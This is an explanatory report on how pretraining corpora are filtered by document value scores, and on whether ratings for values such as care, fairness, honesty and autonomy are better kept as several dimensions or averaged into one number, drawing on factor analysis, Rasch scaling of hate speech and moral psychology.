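# Dimensionality of document value scores and the cost of collapsing them to one number

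## Document value scores and how their dimensions are counted

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a corpus of web pages, books and code. Developers choose what goes into that corpus, but they cannot read it all, so they use another model to score the documents and then keep or drop text by score. Many of these scores concern quality, such as how much a page would teach a student, and some concern values. A *document value score* is a number for how much a text exhibits or promotes a value such as care or honesty. A person, a language model or a classifier (a smaller model trained only to sort text) may assign the score.

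A rater can score one document on several *attributes*. On a scale from 0 to 5, a document might score 4 for care, 4 for fairness, 1 for honesty and 3 for respect for autonomy. This list of scores is the document's *value profile*. Filtering requires a ranking, and the easy way to get one is to average each profile into a *total score*, which is 3 in this case. A document that scores 3 on every attribute gets the same total.

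How much information averaging loses depends on the dimensionality of the four attributes, meaning how many separate things they measure. If the scores nearly always rise and fall together, the lone 1 for honesty is probably a slip, and averaging corrects for it. If honesty varies on its own, averaging hides that the document is kind but dishonest. One view of web text is that a single general dimension is enough. Another is that text carries several distinct values. A third is that the scores move together because the rater's overall impression of a document influences every score, which psychologists call *halo*.

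### From rubric to cutoff

The usual scoring pipeline grew out of work on quality. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *PROPELLA-1*, trace it to FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus that its makers selected for educational value. It has four steps:

1. Somebody writes a rubric, the instructions that define the scale.
2. A large language model rates a sample of documents by that rubric.
3. The developers train a small classifier to imitate those ratings and run it over the whole corpus, which the large model would be too expensive to read.
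4. They pick a cutoff and drop everything on the wrong side of it.

Published safety pipelines mostly follow this recipe, usually with a single score per document. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and give a short reason for each score. Two cheaper raters then scored the rest: a mid-sized language model with the same prompt, and a classifier trained on the GPT-4o-mini ratings. The final score is the higher of the two, because the team would rather flag a harmless page than miss an unsafe one. One of their training sets includes only documents with a final score of 0.

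Their rubric puts very different kinds of content on one scale. Mild swearing scores 1. Amateur financial advice and indirect mentions of religion score 2. Insults to social groups score 3, as do brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crimes. Hate speech, instructions for illegal acts and leaks of personal data score 5. The rater must give the highest level that applies and must not add points up. The rubric therefore collapses the attributes into their maximum before anyone sees a profile of separate scores. This avoids *compensation*, the property of an average by which a high score on one attribute offsets a low score on another, so a page full of good advice cannot offset one threat. However, an ethnic stereotype and a news item that briefly mentions a gun still get the same score of 3.

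In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the released classifier over the open corpus Dolma 3. Of the distinct documents, 77.4% scored 0 and only 4.7% reached their cutoff of 3. They also used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to re-rate 975 documents that had scored 5. The re-rating confirmed 2.7% of them and classed 61% as benign. Typical mistakes were safety data sheets, domain-name records and source code. These errors were tolerable for their purpose because a flagged document stayed in the corpus and only gained a short moral comment. But the comments drew on a constitution of 35 articles in six domains, including honesty and relationships, while the researchers used a single harm score to select the flagged half of the documents that received comments. The other half was a random sample of benign documents.

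In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had a narrower target, which was to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small fine-tuned classifier gave every document one harmfulness score, and moving the cutoff traded safety against usefulness. At a cutoff of 0.939, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing yields 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. A single score is easy to defend here because the target is close to being one topic, which is much less true of "good values".

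Some developers don't use a graded score. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed talk about AI systems with a blocklist, a yes-or-no test that flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection of individual harms to later work.

A few papers are exceptions, using or proposing more than one number per document. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, trained a classifier with a separate output for each of five kinds of harm. The scoring prompt in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) returns two numbers per web document, one for quality and one for misalignment. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes placing each document on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's map of basic human values and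 keeping those within a set distance of a target point, which would use the document's whole value profile. Idahl and colleagues object to single scores, arguing that one number mixes up several kinds of quality. Their models label 18 properties per document, and the largest takes about 10 GPU-hours per million documents, so compute alone does not force anyone to use one number. But only one of the 18 properties covers harmful content in general, and none covers care, fairness, honesty or autonomy.

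### Correlations, factors and components

Counting dimensions starts with the correlation between each pair of attributes, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two scores have no linear relation. Four attributes make six pairs, and the *correlation matrix* arranges their correlations in a square grid, with 1s on the diagonal because each attribute correlates perfectly with itself.

The common factor model is a guess about where those correlations come from. It supposes a *factor*, an unobserved variable that moves several attribute scores together. For each attribute:

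score = loading × factor + remainder

The *loading* is the strength of the link between an attribute and the factor, and all variables have mean 0 and variance 1. *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* sets out the same equation for a three-item questionnaire. The remainder combines measurement error with *specific variance*, the reliable variation that belongs to only one attribute. A single rating per document is not enough to separate the two. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two attributes is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56.

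*Principal components* are weighted combinations of the scores, calculated without assuming what causes them. The first component captures as much of the scores' variance as possible, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as it can while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A component's *eigenvalue* is the amount of variance it captures, in units where each attribute has a variance of 1. The eigenvalues for four attributes therefore add up to 4, and each is 1 if the attributes are uncorrelated.

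Take a matrix in which every correlation is 0.6. Its eigenvalues are 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. In a matrix this regular the arithmetic is short: the first component weights all four attributes equally, and its eigenvalue is the sum of any row, 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6. Now suppose instead that the attributes form two pairs:

| | Care | Fairness | Honesty | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
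| Fairness | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Honesty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Autonomy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The row sum is now 2.0. The second component contrasts care and fairness with honesty and autonomy, so the cross-pair numbers change sign and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2. The other two eigenvalues are 0.4 each.

In both matrices, the plain average of the four scores is the best single summary. It captures 70% of the variance in the first matrix and 50% in the second. In the second, the contrast between the pairs accounts for another 30%, which is most of what the average misses. A developer who averages these profiles cannot tell a caring, fair, dishonest text from an honest, uncaring one.

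Factor analysis gives smaller percentages than principal components because it counts only the variance that attributes share. In the first matrix, one factor with four loadings of about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) reproduces every correlation exactly. That factor accounts for 60% of the variance. The first principal component accounts for 10 points more because it also includes some variance that the attributes don't share. No single factor can reproduce the correlations in the second matrix. If one did, the care–fairness correlation times the honesty–autonomy correlation would equal the care–honesty correlation times the fairness–autonomy correlation, since both are the product of the same four loadings. The first product is 0.36 and the second is 0.04.

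Two factors, one per pair of attributes, fit the correlations, with a correlation of one third between the factors. A general factor on which all four attributes load, plus a contrast, also fits, and the correlations give no basis for choosing between these descriptions. Four attributes are also too few for a fair test. If each attribute may load on both factors, the model has seven free loadings to fit six correlations and will fit almost anything, whereas with six attributes it can fail to fit.

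The percentage reported for a factor depends on the total it is measured against. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), a factor analysis of language models' answers to questionnaires, the first factor of a moral-values questionnaire accounts for 23.5% of all item variance, but 70.9% of the variance covered by the two retained factors.

### How many factors to keep

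*Risky Business* calls choosing how many factors to keep the most important decision in factor analysis. An old rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a component should explain more variance than a single attribute does. But in a finite sample, chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even when no factor exists, so the rule tends to keep too many components.

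Parallel analysis corrects for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real data, computes the eigenvalues of each, and keeps a real factor only while its eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding random one, usually taken at the 95th percentile. In *Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5*, a study of an Arabic personality questionnaire, the fifth eigenvalue was 1.09 and the random threshold was 1.33, so the old rule would keep five factors, but parallel analysis kept four. Choosing the number of factors still involves judgment, and the researchers extracted five because the theory behind the questionnaire has five.

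It matters even more with a corpus, where the sample can be very large. With 100,000 documents and four attributes, the random eigenvalues all lie within about 0.02 of 1, and parallel analysis on components reduces to the above-1 rule. That rule can also keep too few factors. If the cross-pair correlations in the table rise from 0.2 to 0.45, the eigenvalues become 2.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. Only one exceeds 1, although the matrix still has two factors, now with a correlation of 0.75.

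A second version of parallel analysis first replaces the 1s on the diagonal with an estimate of each attribute's shared variance. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used it with 500 random tables in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. It would keep both factors in the matrix just described, because the second eigenvalue is then about 0.1 and the random threshold is close to 0. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* prefers the component version, which has often done better in simulations. So two respectable methods can give different counts for the same ratings. With samples this large, the size of a second factor is probably more informative than whether it passes the threshold.

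### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers often report a simpler figure, Cronbach's alpha, as evidence that several ratings belong together. It estimates the *reliability* of the total score, the share of its variance that is not measurement error. In standardized form, with k attributes and an average correlation of r between them:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The all-0.6 matrix gives an alpha of 2.4 / 2.8, or 0.86. The two-pair matrix has an average correlation of one third, which gives an alpha of 0.67. This lower alpha is not evidence of a second factor, because the formula uses only the number of attributes and their average correlation, not how the correlations are arranged.

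| Attributes | Correlations | Factors | Largest eigenvalues | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | all 0.6 | 1 | 2.8, 0.4 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.6 within pairs, 0.2 across | 2 | 2.0, 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.6 within pairs, 0.45 across | 2 | 2.5, 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.6 within two groups of six, 0.2 across | 2 | 5.2, 2.8 | 0.88 |

The last row has the same structure as the second but more attributes in each group, and the added length alone raises its alpha above that of the true one-factor case. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* repeats an older calculation by Cortina in which three completely independent dimensions give an alpha of 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with eighteen. The same review treats an alpha above 0.90 as a warning that items repeat each other. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* explains that internal consistency is necessary for a single dimension but not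 sufficient to show one. An alpha of 0.9 for documents rated on a dozen values is therefore very little evidence of how many dimensions there are.

### What the count depends on

The number of factors depends on which documents are analyzed. Suppose 80% of documents touch on no values and score 0 on all four attributes, close to the 77.4% that Minder and colleagues found at 0 on the safety scale. In the other 20%, suppose the attributes are unrelated, each with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Every pair of attributes then correlates at 0.88 across the whole corpus, and a factor analysis finds one dominant factor, which measures only whether a document talks about values. Without the documents that score 0 throughout, the correlations drop to zero. Two careful teams could therefore rate the same web and report opposite answers if one used a random sample and the other used pages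 with some moral content.

Findings about raters on one kind of document also may not hold for another. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on synthetic test documents, and a large prompted model performed best. When they added that model as a second filter on real pretraining text, dangerous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest this happened because real documents differ from synthetic ones.

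Definitions in the rubric can overlap. If the entry for honesty includes not misleading people to their harm, it already covers part of care, so the two scores will correlate whatever the text is like. Scoring values together rather than separately may also affect the results. *MoVa* (2025), a project on classifying morals and values in text, recommends scoring all related concepts at once, which saves money but also means the rater considers every value at the same time.

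The most important distinction is whether a score records that a document mentions a value or that it upholds one. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) labels mentions, counting a sentence as moral if any of 19 Schwartz values is present in it. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) scores direction, from −10 for text that strongly opposes a value to +10 for text that strongly supports it. If an advice column recommends a kind lie, labeling mentions marks both care and honesty as present, which pushes their correlation up. A directional score pushes it down, because care is positive and honesty is negative. In the blank-document example, a signed scale would bring the 0.88 down to zero if support and opposition balanced out.

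The distinction affects a lot of text. Mendu and colleagues label each page as safe, topical (it discusses a harm, like a suicide-prevention article) or toxic (it promotes one). Toxic pages made up 2.1–4.1% of the web corpora they examined and topical pages 3.4–10.6%, so a score based only on whether a page mentions harm would probably catch more discussion of harm than promotion of it. Some of the brief mentions that Maini and colleagues score as 3 are discussion of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on context. One solution is to judge both relevance and polarity, as *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) does with a combined check of its training documents.

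Scores also depend on which model assigns them. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports principal components across seven language models that scored the same texts on the same constructs. If the models were interchangeable, the first component would explain nearly all the variance. It explained 60% on average, and 85% for sentiment, the only construct on which the models agreed fairly strongly. A correlation matrix from one model's ratings may therefore differ from another's, even when the documents and rubric are the same.

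### The state of the direct evidence

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a factor analysis of web documents' ratings for care, fairness, honesty and autonomy. The nearest studies analyze something else. *Same Text, Different Numbers* computes components across raters for one construct at a time, so its components cannot show whether two constructs are distinct. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* analyzes models' answers about themselves. Zhao and colleagues reduced 79 features of how AI agents behave at work to six factors.

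The missing study would not be hard to run. It needs a random sample of web pages, a second sample rich in moral content, a signed rubric with at least six attributes, and more than one rater. Until someone runs it, the evidence has to come from ratings of hate speech, moral content, student essays and text quality. Most of those collections have a smaller share of blank documents than the web does, which alone could make their correlations lower than those in a web corpus.

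## The view that one general dimension is enough

Ratings of hate speech provide the best evidence for a single dimension. Insults, threats and calls for genocide are different kinds of speech, but a reader can place them all on one scale from mild to extreme hostility. If scores for care, fairness, honesty and autonomy also fit on one scale, a total score keeps nearly everything that matters in a value profile.

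### One scale for hate speech

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, set out to measure hate speech as a quantity, like temperature, instead of sorting comments into hateful and harmless. For their Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 11,143 annotators labeled 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Less than 1% of online comments are hateful by a yes-or-no standard, so the team oversampled comments that a pilot model had scored as likely hate speech or likely support for a group. Each annotator read 26 comments, including six from a small shared set that let the team compare annotators who otherwise read different comments.

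The annotators answered ten questions about each comment. Psychometricians call such questions *items*, and the items work like the attributes in a rubric. Nine cover sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, dehumanization, calls for violence, calls for genocide, whether the comment attacks or defends the group, and whether it calls the group inferior. The tenth asks directly whether the comment is hate speech.

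To get one score per comment, the team used a many-facet Rasch model, which belongs to a tradition that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch founded:

log [p(k) / p(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

Here p(k) is the probability that a rater gives a comment answer k on some item, for example "strongly agree", and p(k − 1) is the probability of the next milder answer, "agree". The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks the harsher of the two. Four terms determine it:

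- θ is the comment's hate speech score.
- δ is the item's difficulty, meaning how hateful a comment has to be before raters tend to endorse the item.
- α is the rater's severity. A severe rater, in this usage, is one who is reluctant to call anything hateful.
- τ(k) is the extra step from answer k − 1 to answer k.

All four terms are on the same scale, measured in logits. The estimated difficulties ran from −2.62 for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide, in an order consistent with the team's predictions. The table shows what four of those difficulties imply for three imaginary comments, for a rater of average severity (α = 0) and with each item treated as a yes-or-no question.

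| Item | Difficulty | "Yes" if θ = −1 | "Yes" if θ = 1 | "Yes" if θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the group inferior | −0.51 | 38% | 82% | 97% |
| Dehumanizes | 0.61 | 17% | 60% | 92% |
| Calls for violence | 2.22 | 4% | 23% | 69% |
| Calls for genocide | 3.11 | 2% | 11% | 47% |

A rater who is one logit more severe would call the middle comment dehumanizing 35% of the time instead of 60%.

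The middle comment has an uneven profile, high on inferiority and low on genocide, but a single number produced the whole profile, so uneven profiles alone don't show that there are several dimensions. Weak correlations aren't enough either. Suppose half of all comments are insulting, 2% call for genocide, and every comment that calls for genocide is also insulting. One dimension explains this pattern perfectly, yet the correlation between the two items is only 0.14, because one is common and the other is rare. A factor analysis of such correlations can find a second factor that reflects only rarity. Some values probably come up far less often than others in web text, so anyone who finds several factors in value ratings of that text would have to rule this out.

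The model also justifies adding up a rater's answers. If the model holds, the unweighted sum contains all the information in those answers about θ, so two comments with the same sum from the same rater should get the same score, regardless of which items contributed the points. The model held by the usual checks. All ten items had fit statistics within the conventional range of 0.7 to 1.3, and the reliability of the comment scores was 0.94.

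Two further results support using a single score, provided that it comes from several questions. Agreement among raters on the direct hate speech question explained only 36% of the variance in the full scale, so asking one question is a poor substitute for asking ten. A classifier could, however, learn the full scale directly. The best language model that Kennedy and colleagues trained on the total score reached a correlation of 0.839 with it, and the same model reached 0.843 when trained to predict the ten answers first and then combine them. This comparison is fair for anyone who wants only the total, but it doesn't test whether the ten answers are useful for something else.

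### Language models as raters

Web-scale filtering relies on language models, so the scale is of limited use there unless they can produce it. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the ten questions for 5,990 of the comments. They then fitted the Rasch model to these answers alone, merging answer options as they had been for the human data. The rank correlation between the resulting comment scores and the human ones, which compares only the order of the comments, was 0.916.

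The spacing of the items matched the human scale less well. Respect, attack and insult were about as far apart as they are for human raters, but dehumanization, violence and genocide were much more spread out, because the models endorsed them only on stronger evidence. About 88% of the human raters and about 88% of the models labeled one comment about violence against disabled people as violent, but 75% of the human raters also labeled it genocidal, compared with only 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models apply the severe items more literally than people do, but the overall label "hate speech" more broadly.

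Several answer scales also had steps out of order. The steps τ(k) should rise with k, because "strongly agree" should require more of the measured quality than "agree". The steps for dehumanization, violence and genocide followed no overall order, and insult and status each had one step out of place. The models still agreed fairly well on the violence item, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement between raters) of 0.758. Agreement between raters therefore doesn't guarantee that a five-point scale has five meaningful points.

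The 0.916 is good evidence that the total score is reproducible, but much weaker evidence that hate speech has one dimension. Both scales came from the same ten items and from a model that allows only one dimension, so neither could have shown a second. If hate speech had two dimensions, and the language models and people scored both alike, their totals would still agree. The comments were also fairly clear cases, since at least 75% of each comment's human raters had agreed on which single group it targeted.

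The order of the comments also depends partly on things other than hatefulness. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group, the model's threshold for that group differed significantly from its usual one. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than human scores would predict, and most did the reverse for comments about gay people. Asking the questions in reverse order, with genocide first, made four models significantly more reluctant to give hateful ratings. A filter that uses one model and one prompt applies the same question order to every document, but that doesn't remove the differences between target groups.

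### Harm as the common core

Hate speech is one narrow topic, so a defender of the total score needs a reason to expect a general factor outside it. Schein and Gray (2017) offer one in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*. They propose that people judge an act by comparing it with a mental template of harm, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. In their account, people condemn an act in proportion to the norm it violates, the negative feeling it arouses and the harm they perceive in it, which is a matter of degree. They explain that people who find disobedience or impurity immoral do so because they perceive a victim, even when others don't.

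In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), proponents of the theory report that acts closer to the template draw more robust moral judgments. They argue that their studies disconfirm moral foundations theory, which proposes several distinct moral concerns. A critical reply, also published by SPSP, accepts that reducing every moral construct to harm would be an exciting simplification but asks whether it is too good to be true.

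If Schein and Gray are right, ratings of unkind, unfair and deceptive text should rise together, because a rater perceives harm in all of them. But the theory explains why people condemn acts, which is only part of what a document value score records, since a score can also reflect support for a value. For example, a clear explanation of how to check a statistic supports honesty but involves no agent, victim or harm, and nothing in the theory implies that it should also score high on care. Perceived harm also depends on the rater, so a general factor that arises this way could reflect the rater as much as the text.

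### Why equal weights work

The other general argument is statistical and doesn't depend on a theory of morality. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes examined predictions of outcomes such as students' grades from several indicators. Standardizing the indicators and adding them with equal weights predicted the outcomes better than expert judges did. It often did about as well on new cases as weights fitted by regression, because fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. Accuracy depended on choosing relevant indicators and knowing whether a higher value of each was better or worse.

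For example, suppose four attributes all correlate with each other at 0.6, and a developer believes that care, fairness, honesty and autonomy should have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The score with those weights correlates at 0.99 with the plain average. There is then little point in arguing about the weights, since almost any positive weights give nearly the same ranking. The correlation is 0.95 with the two-pair matrix from the previous section (0.6 within pairs, 0.2 across), and 0.91 with uncorrelated attributes. So even a developer who thinks that text carries several values may lose little by averaging them, as long as the goal is some mixture of all four.

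The result weakens quickly when the goal is a single attribute, such as honesty. If all the attributes correlate at 0.6, their total correlates with honesty at 0.84. In the two-pair matrix, that correlation falls to 0.71. It falls to 0.04 if honesty correlates at −0.3 with each of the other three attributes and those three still correlate at 0.6 with each other. Choosing documents by their total then does almost nothing to select honest ones. Equal weights are safe only when the attributes correlate positively, and nobody has published those correlations for web text.

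Dawes could also compare the sums with grades, which existed independently of the indicators. A document's total value score has no such outcome to be compared with until somebody trains a model on the selected text and measures the model's behavior.

### Whether models rank moral violations consistently

If wrongness is a single quantity for language models, they should be able to rank violations of different moral principles. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* with one-sentence descriptions of acts that violate seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. A model saw two acts at a time and chose the morally worse one. The team tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both presentation orders, for five models, which produced 60 sets of choices. They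 took the probability of each choice from the model's distribution over its first output word.

The test is for transitivity. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it must also judge A worse than C, or no ranking can represent its choices. Wasson and colleagues applied three versions of the requirement:

| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, with every choice at least 50% likely to follow it | 36 of 60 |
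| One ranking, with every choice at least 90% likely to follow it | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several rankings, with the model drawing on a different one each time | 13 of 60 |

Thirty-six of 60 is far above chance, since only 0.24% of possible patterns of 21 choices fit any ranking. The models also tended to agree on which principles ranked highest and lowest. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, and authority and loyalty took the bottom two places in 20. But the rankings were fragile. Swapping which act came first changed the ranking or its inconsistencies in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm first of the seven principles in one order and sixth in the other. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, with 10 of its 12 sets meeting the weakest requirement and 6 meeting the 90% requirement.

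The problem disappeared for four of the five models when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of probabilities. Each of the four then had a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. But these averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets behind them, and Wasson and colleagues call this an artifact. A defender could answer that averaging is meant to cancel out the effect of presentation order, and that separate models would not converge on one ranking by accident. The convergence could also be due to the materials. At every level, people had rated the violations of physical care as more severe than those of loyalty, so the models may have been ranking the severity of particular acts, with no general view about principles. A ranking by severity would fit the single-dimension view well.

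People do better on one of these tests. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the study of human participants that Wasson and colleagues adapted, every participant's choices fitted a mixture of transitive rankings, while a statistical model with tight bounds on error performed poorly. The comparison probably favors people, because a test on a limited number of human choices has to allow for sampling error, and the test on the language models' exact probabilities did not. The language models also had to answer without reasoning first, and none of the five is a current flagship.

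A rater that gives each document a number can't produce a cycle, because numbers can always be ordered. Documents can therefore always be ranked by value score, even when the same rater would contradict that ranking in direct comparisons. Passing the transitivity test would not have shown that morality has one dimension, since a fixed weighted sum of seven separate concerns is also transitive.

### A scale built to have one dimension

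The hate speech scale has a similar weakness as evidence, because its makers aimed for one dimension from the start. They first described levels of hatefulness, from support for a group to calls for genocide, and then wrote items to cover that range. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) state in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* that researchers using Rasch measurement look for data that fit the model rather than adjusting the model to fit the data.

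Researchers therefore respond to poor fit by adjusting the data or the scale. Kennedy and colleagues ran the scaling four times, each time removing more low-quality raters and merging answer options that raters had used inconsistently. They kept 7,619 of the 11,143 raters. They removed some for rushing or missing obvious target groups, but others because their answers were too erratic or too regular for the model. The items on inferiority, dehumanization, violence and genocide eventually went from five answer options to two. Sachdeva and Boudol write that misfit can also be informative about the construct, which is what the scale is supposed to measure. Kennedy's team did revise some details of the construct. It considered merging neighboring levels, and by 2022 it had moved counterspeech, which argues against hate, from the far end of the scale to between supportive and neutral speech. But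 it never seems to have asked whether there should be a second dimension.

Kennedy and colleagues chose not to use factor analysis, which could have answered that. They objected that its results depend on the sample of comments, items and raters, which is fair. They also objected that it treats ordered answers as evenly spaced numbers, but the standard solution is to use polychoric correlations. These estimate how strongly the continuous variables behind two sets of ordered answers are related, and so correct for rare items. A Rasch model gives every item the same strength of connection to θ, so it implies roughly equal polychoric correlations for all pairs of items, but the ones the team reported range from 0.31 to 0.93.

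Even a single factor with unequal loadings, which would allow more variation, looks doubtful here. Genocide and violence correlate at 0.93, and insult and respect at 0.89. If one factor produced all the correlations among these four items, the product rule from the previous section implies that those between an item in one pair and an item in the other would average about 0.91. Sachdeva and colleagues describe violence and genocide as only weakly correlated with the other items. They used a different kind of correlation, which rarity does lower, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that calls for violence might form a second factor, closely related to contempt but separate from it. Sachdeva and colleagues read the same pattern as support for their scale, because items far apart on a spectrum should correlate less.

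*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) used seven interviews about online hate speech to identify eight facets of it, including who is speaking, who is targeted and what the speaker intends. The researchers then wrote 39 candidate items for three of these facets and used exploratory factor analysis to look for underlying structure. This design favors finding several dimensions about as much as the Rasch design favors finding one, so neither establishes how many dimensions hate speech has.

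### Values that are not degrees of one harm

Hate speech suits a single scale because its severe forms nearly always include the mild ones. A comment that calls for killing a group is almost certainly disrespectful to it as well. Care, fairness, honesty and autonomy can't be ordered this way because none is a milder or more extreme form of another. A harsh but accurate book review is honest without being kind, and a leaflet that frightens patients into the right treatment may show care for their health while denying them a choice.

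The Rasch model makes this view testable because it requires items to have the same order of difficulty for every kind of document. Insult is an easier item than genocide on both Reddit and YouTube. For values, the order probably changes with the genre. Honesty may be easier to find than care in technical manuals, and the reverse may be true in condolence messages. If the ratings follow this pattern, no single θ can describe both genres, even if each fits its own scale well. The safety rubric of Maini and colleagues has the same problem within harm, since swearing and leaking someone's address are different kinds of harm rather than degrees of the same one.

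A defender of the total score can concede all this, because filtering only requires a ranking good enough to decide which documents to drop. Neither the spacing between scores nor the meaning of θ matters for that purpose. This reply seems right where the target is close to a single topic, as with the weapons information that Chen and colleagues removed.

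## The view that text carries several distinct values

A single ranking can be enough for a filter aimed at one topic, but moral pluralists doubt that it is enough for "good values". They think people have several separate moral concerns, so a text can appeal strongly to one while ignoring or offending another, and a total score can't show which is which. Two psychological theories develop this view. Both describe people and rest mostly on questionnaires, so applying them to documents takes some care.

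### Moral foundations theory

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgment to five intuitions. Each has a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. Some versions add liberty, which comes closest to respect for autonomy, but the theory has no separate foundation for honesty.

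In moral foundations theory, the foundations are separate but related, so they can be positively correlated. The theory rules out only a single factor behind all of them, which is roughly what Schein and Gray propose when they reduce every moral concern to perceived harm.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory of basic values goes further by predicting which values go together. As Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, ten values lie on a circle in this order: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). Neighboring values express compatible motives, while values on opposite sides of the circle compete. For example, a person who craves novelty will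 usually find it hard to put safety first.

One factor can't produce this pattern. Take six values spaced 60 degrees apart, and let the correlation between any two depend on the angle between them:

correlation = g + h × cos(angle)

Here h is the strength of the circle, and g is the strength of any general factor that raises all the scores together.

| | Circle only (g = 0, h = 0.6) | Circle plus general factor (g = 0.5, h = 0.3) |
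|---|---|---|
| Neighbors (60°) | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Two steps apart (120°) | −0.30 | 0.35 |
| Opposites (180°) | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| Eigenvalues | 2.2, 2.2, then four of 0.4 | 3.2, 1.1, 1.1, then three of 0.2 |

With the circle alone, each value correlates positively with both of its neighbors, but the two neighbors correlate negatively with each other. A one-factor model can't produce this pattern. In such a model, two attributes correlate positively only if their loadings have the same sign, so if A correlates positively with B and B with C, A must also correlate positively with C. A total score would also be nearly useless, because opposite values cancel out and the average of all six captures only 7% of the variance.

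The right-hand column is probably more realistic. Its values still form a circle, although even opposites correlate positively and the first component captures 53% of the variance, which could suggest one dimension at first glance. For two neighboring values and their opposites, a single factor would make the product of the two neighbor correlations equal the product of the two opposite correlations. Here the products are 0.42 (0.65 × 0.65) and 0.04 (0.20 × 0.20). A large first component therefore doesn't refute Schwartz's model, which is tested by checking whether correlations fall with distance around the circle.

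For the four attributes in this report's running example, however, the circle provides weaker support than it seems to. Care resembles benevolence, fairness belongs mostly to universalism, and autonomy is close to self-direction. These three values are consecutive on the circle, so Schwartz's theory predicts positive correlations between them. Sharp conflicts should appear only if the rubric also covers values such as obedience, security or personal success.

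### What the questionnaires found

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items of two kinds. For relevance items, respondents rate how much a consideration matters to right and wrong, such as whether somebody violated standards of purity. For judgment items, they rate how much they agree with a statement, such as that all children need to learn respect for authority. The questionnaire's developers compared several factor models and concluded that five factors were justified.

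However, researchers working across 27 countries later struggled to get a five-factor model of the short form to converge on usable estimates. In *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, Harper and Rhodes did not recover the five factors in a large sample of British voters either.

In another sample of 2,271 respondents, none of the earlier models fit adequately. The model that did fit kept care and fairness intact but divided loyalty, authority and purity into five narrower factors. It also had a general factor and two broader factors, one for concerns about individuals and one for concerns that bind groups. The analysts interpreted the general factor partly as acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with items whatever they say, so it may reflect response habits more than values.

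The wording of items matters too. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analyzed five samples totaling 464,229 people. Its model fit the data much better once it allowed for the difference between relevance and judgment items, so some of the shared variance in the questionnaire comes from the format of the question. A rubric for documents could have the same problem if it phrases some values as "avoids harm" and others as "promotes fairness".

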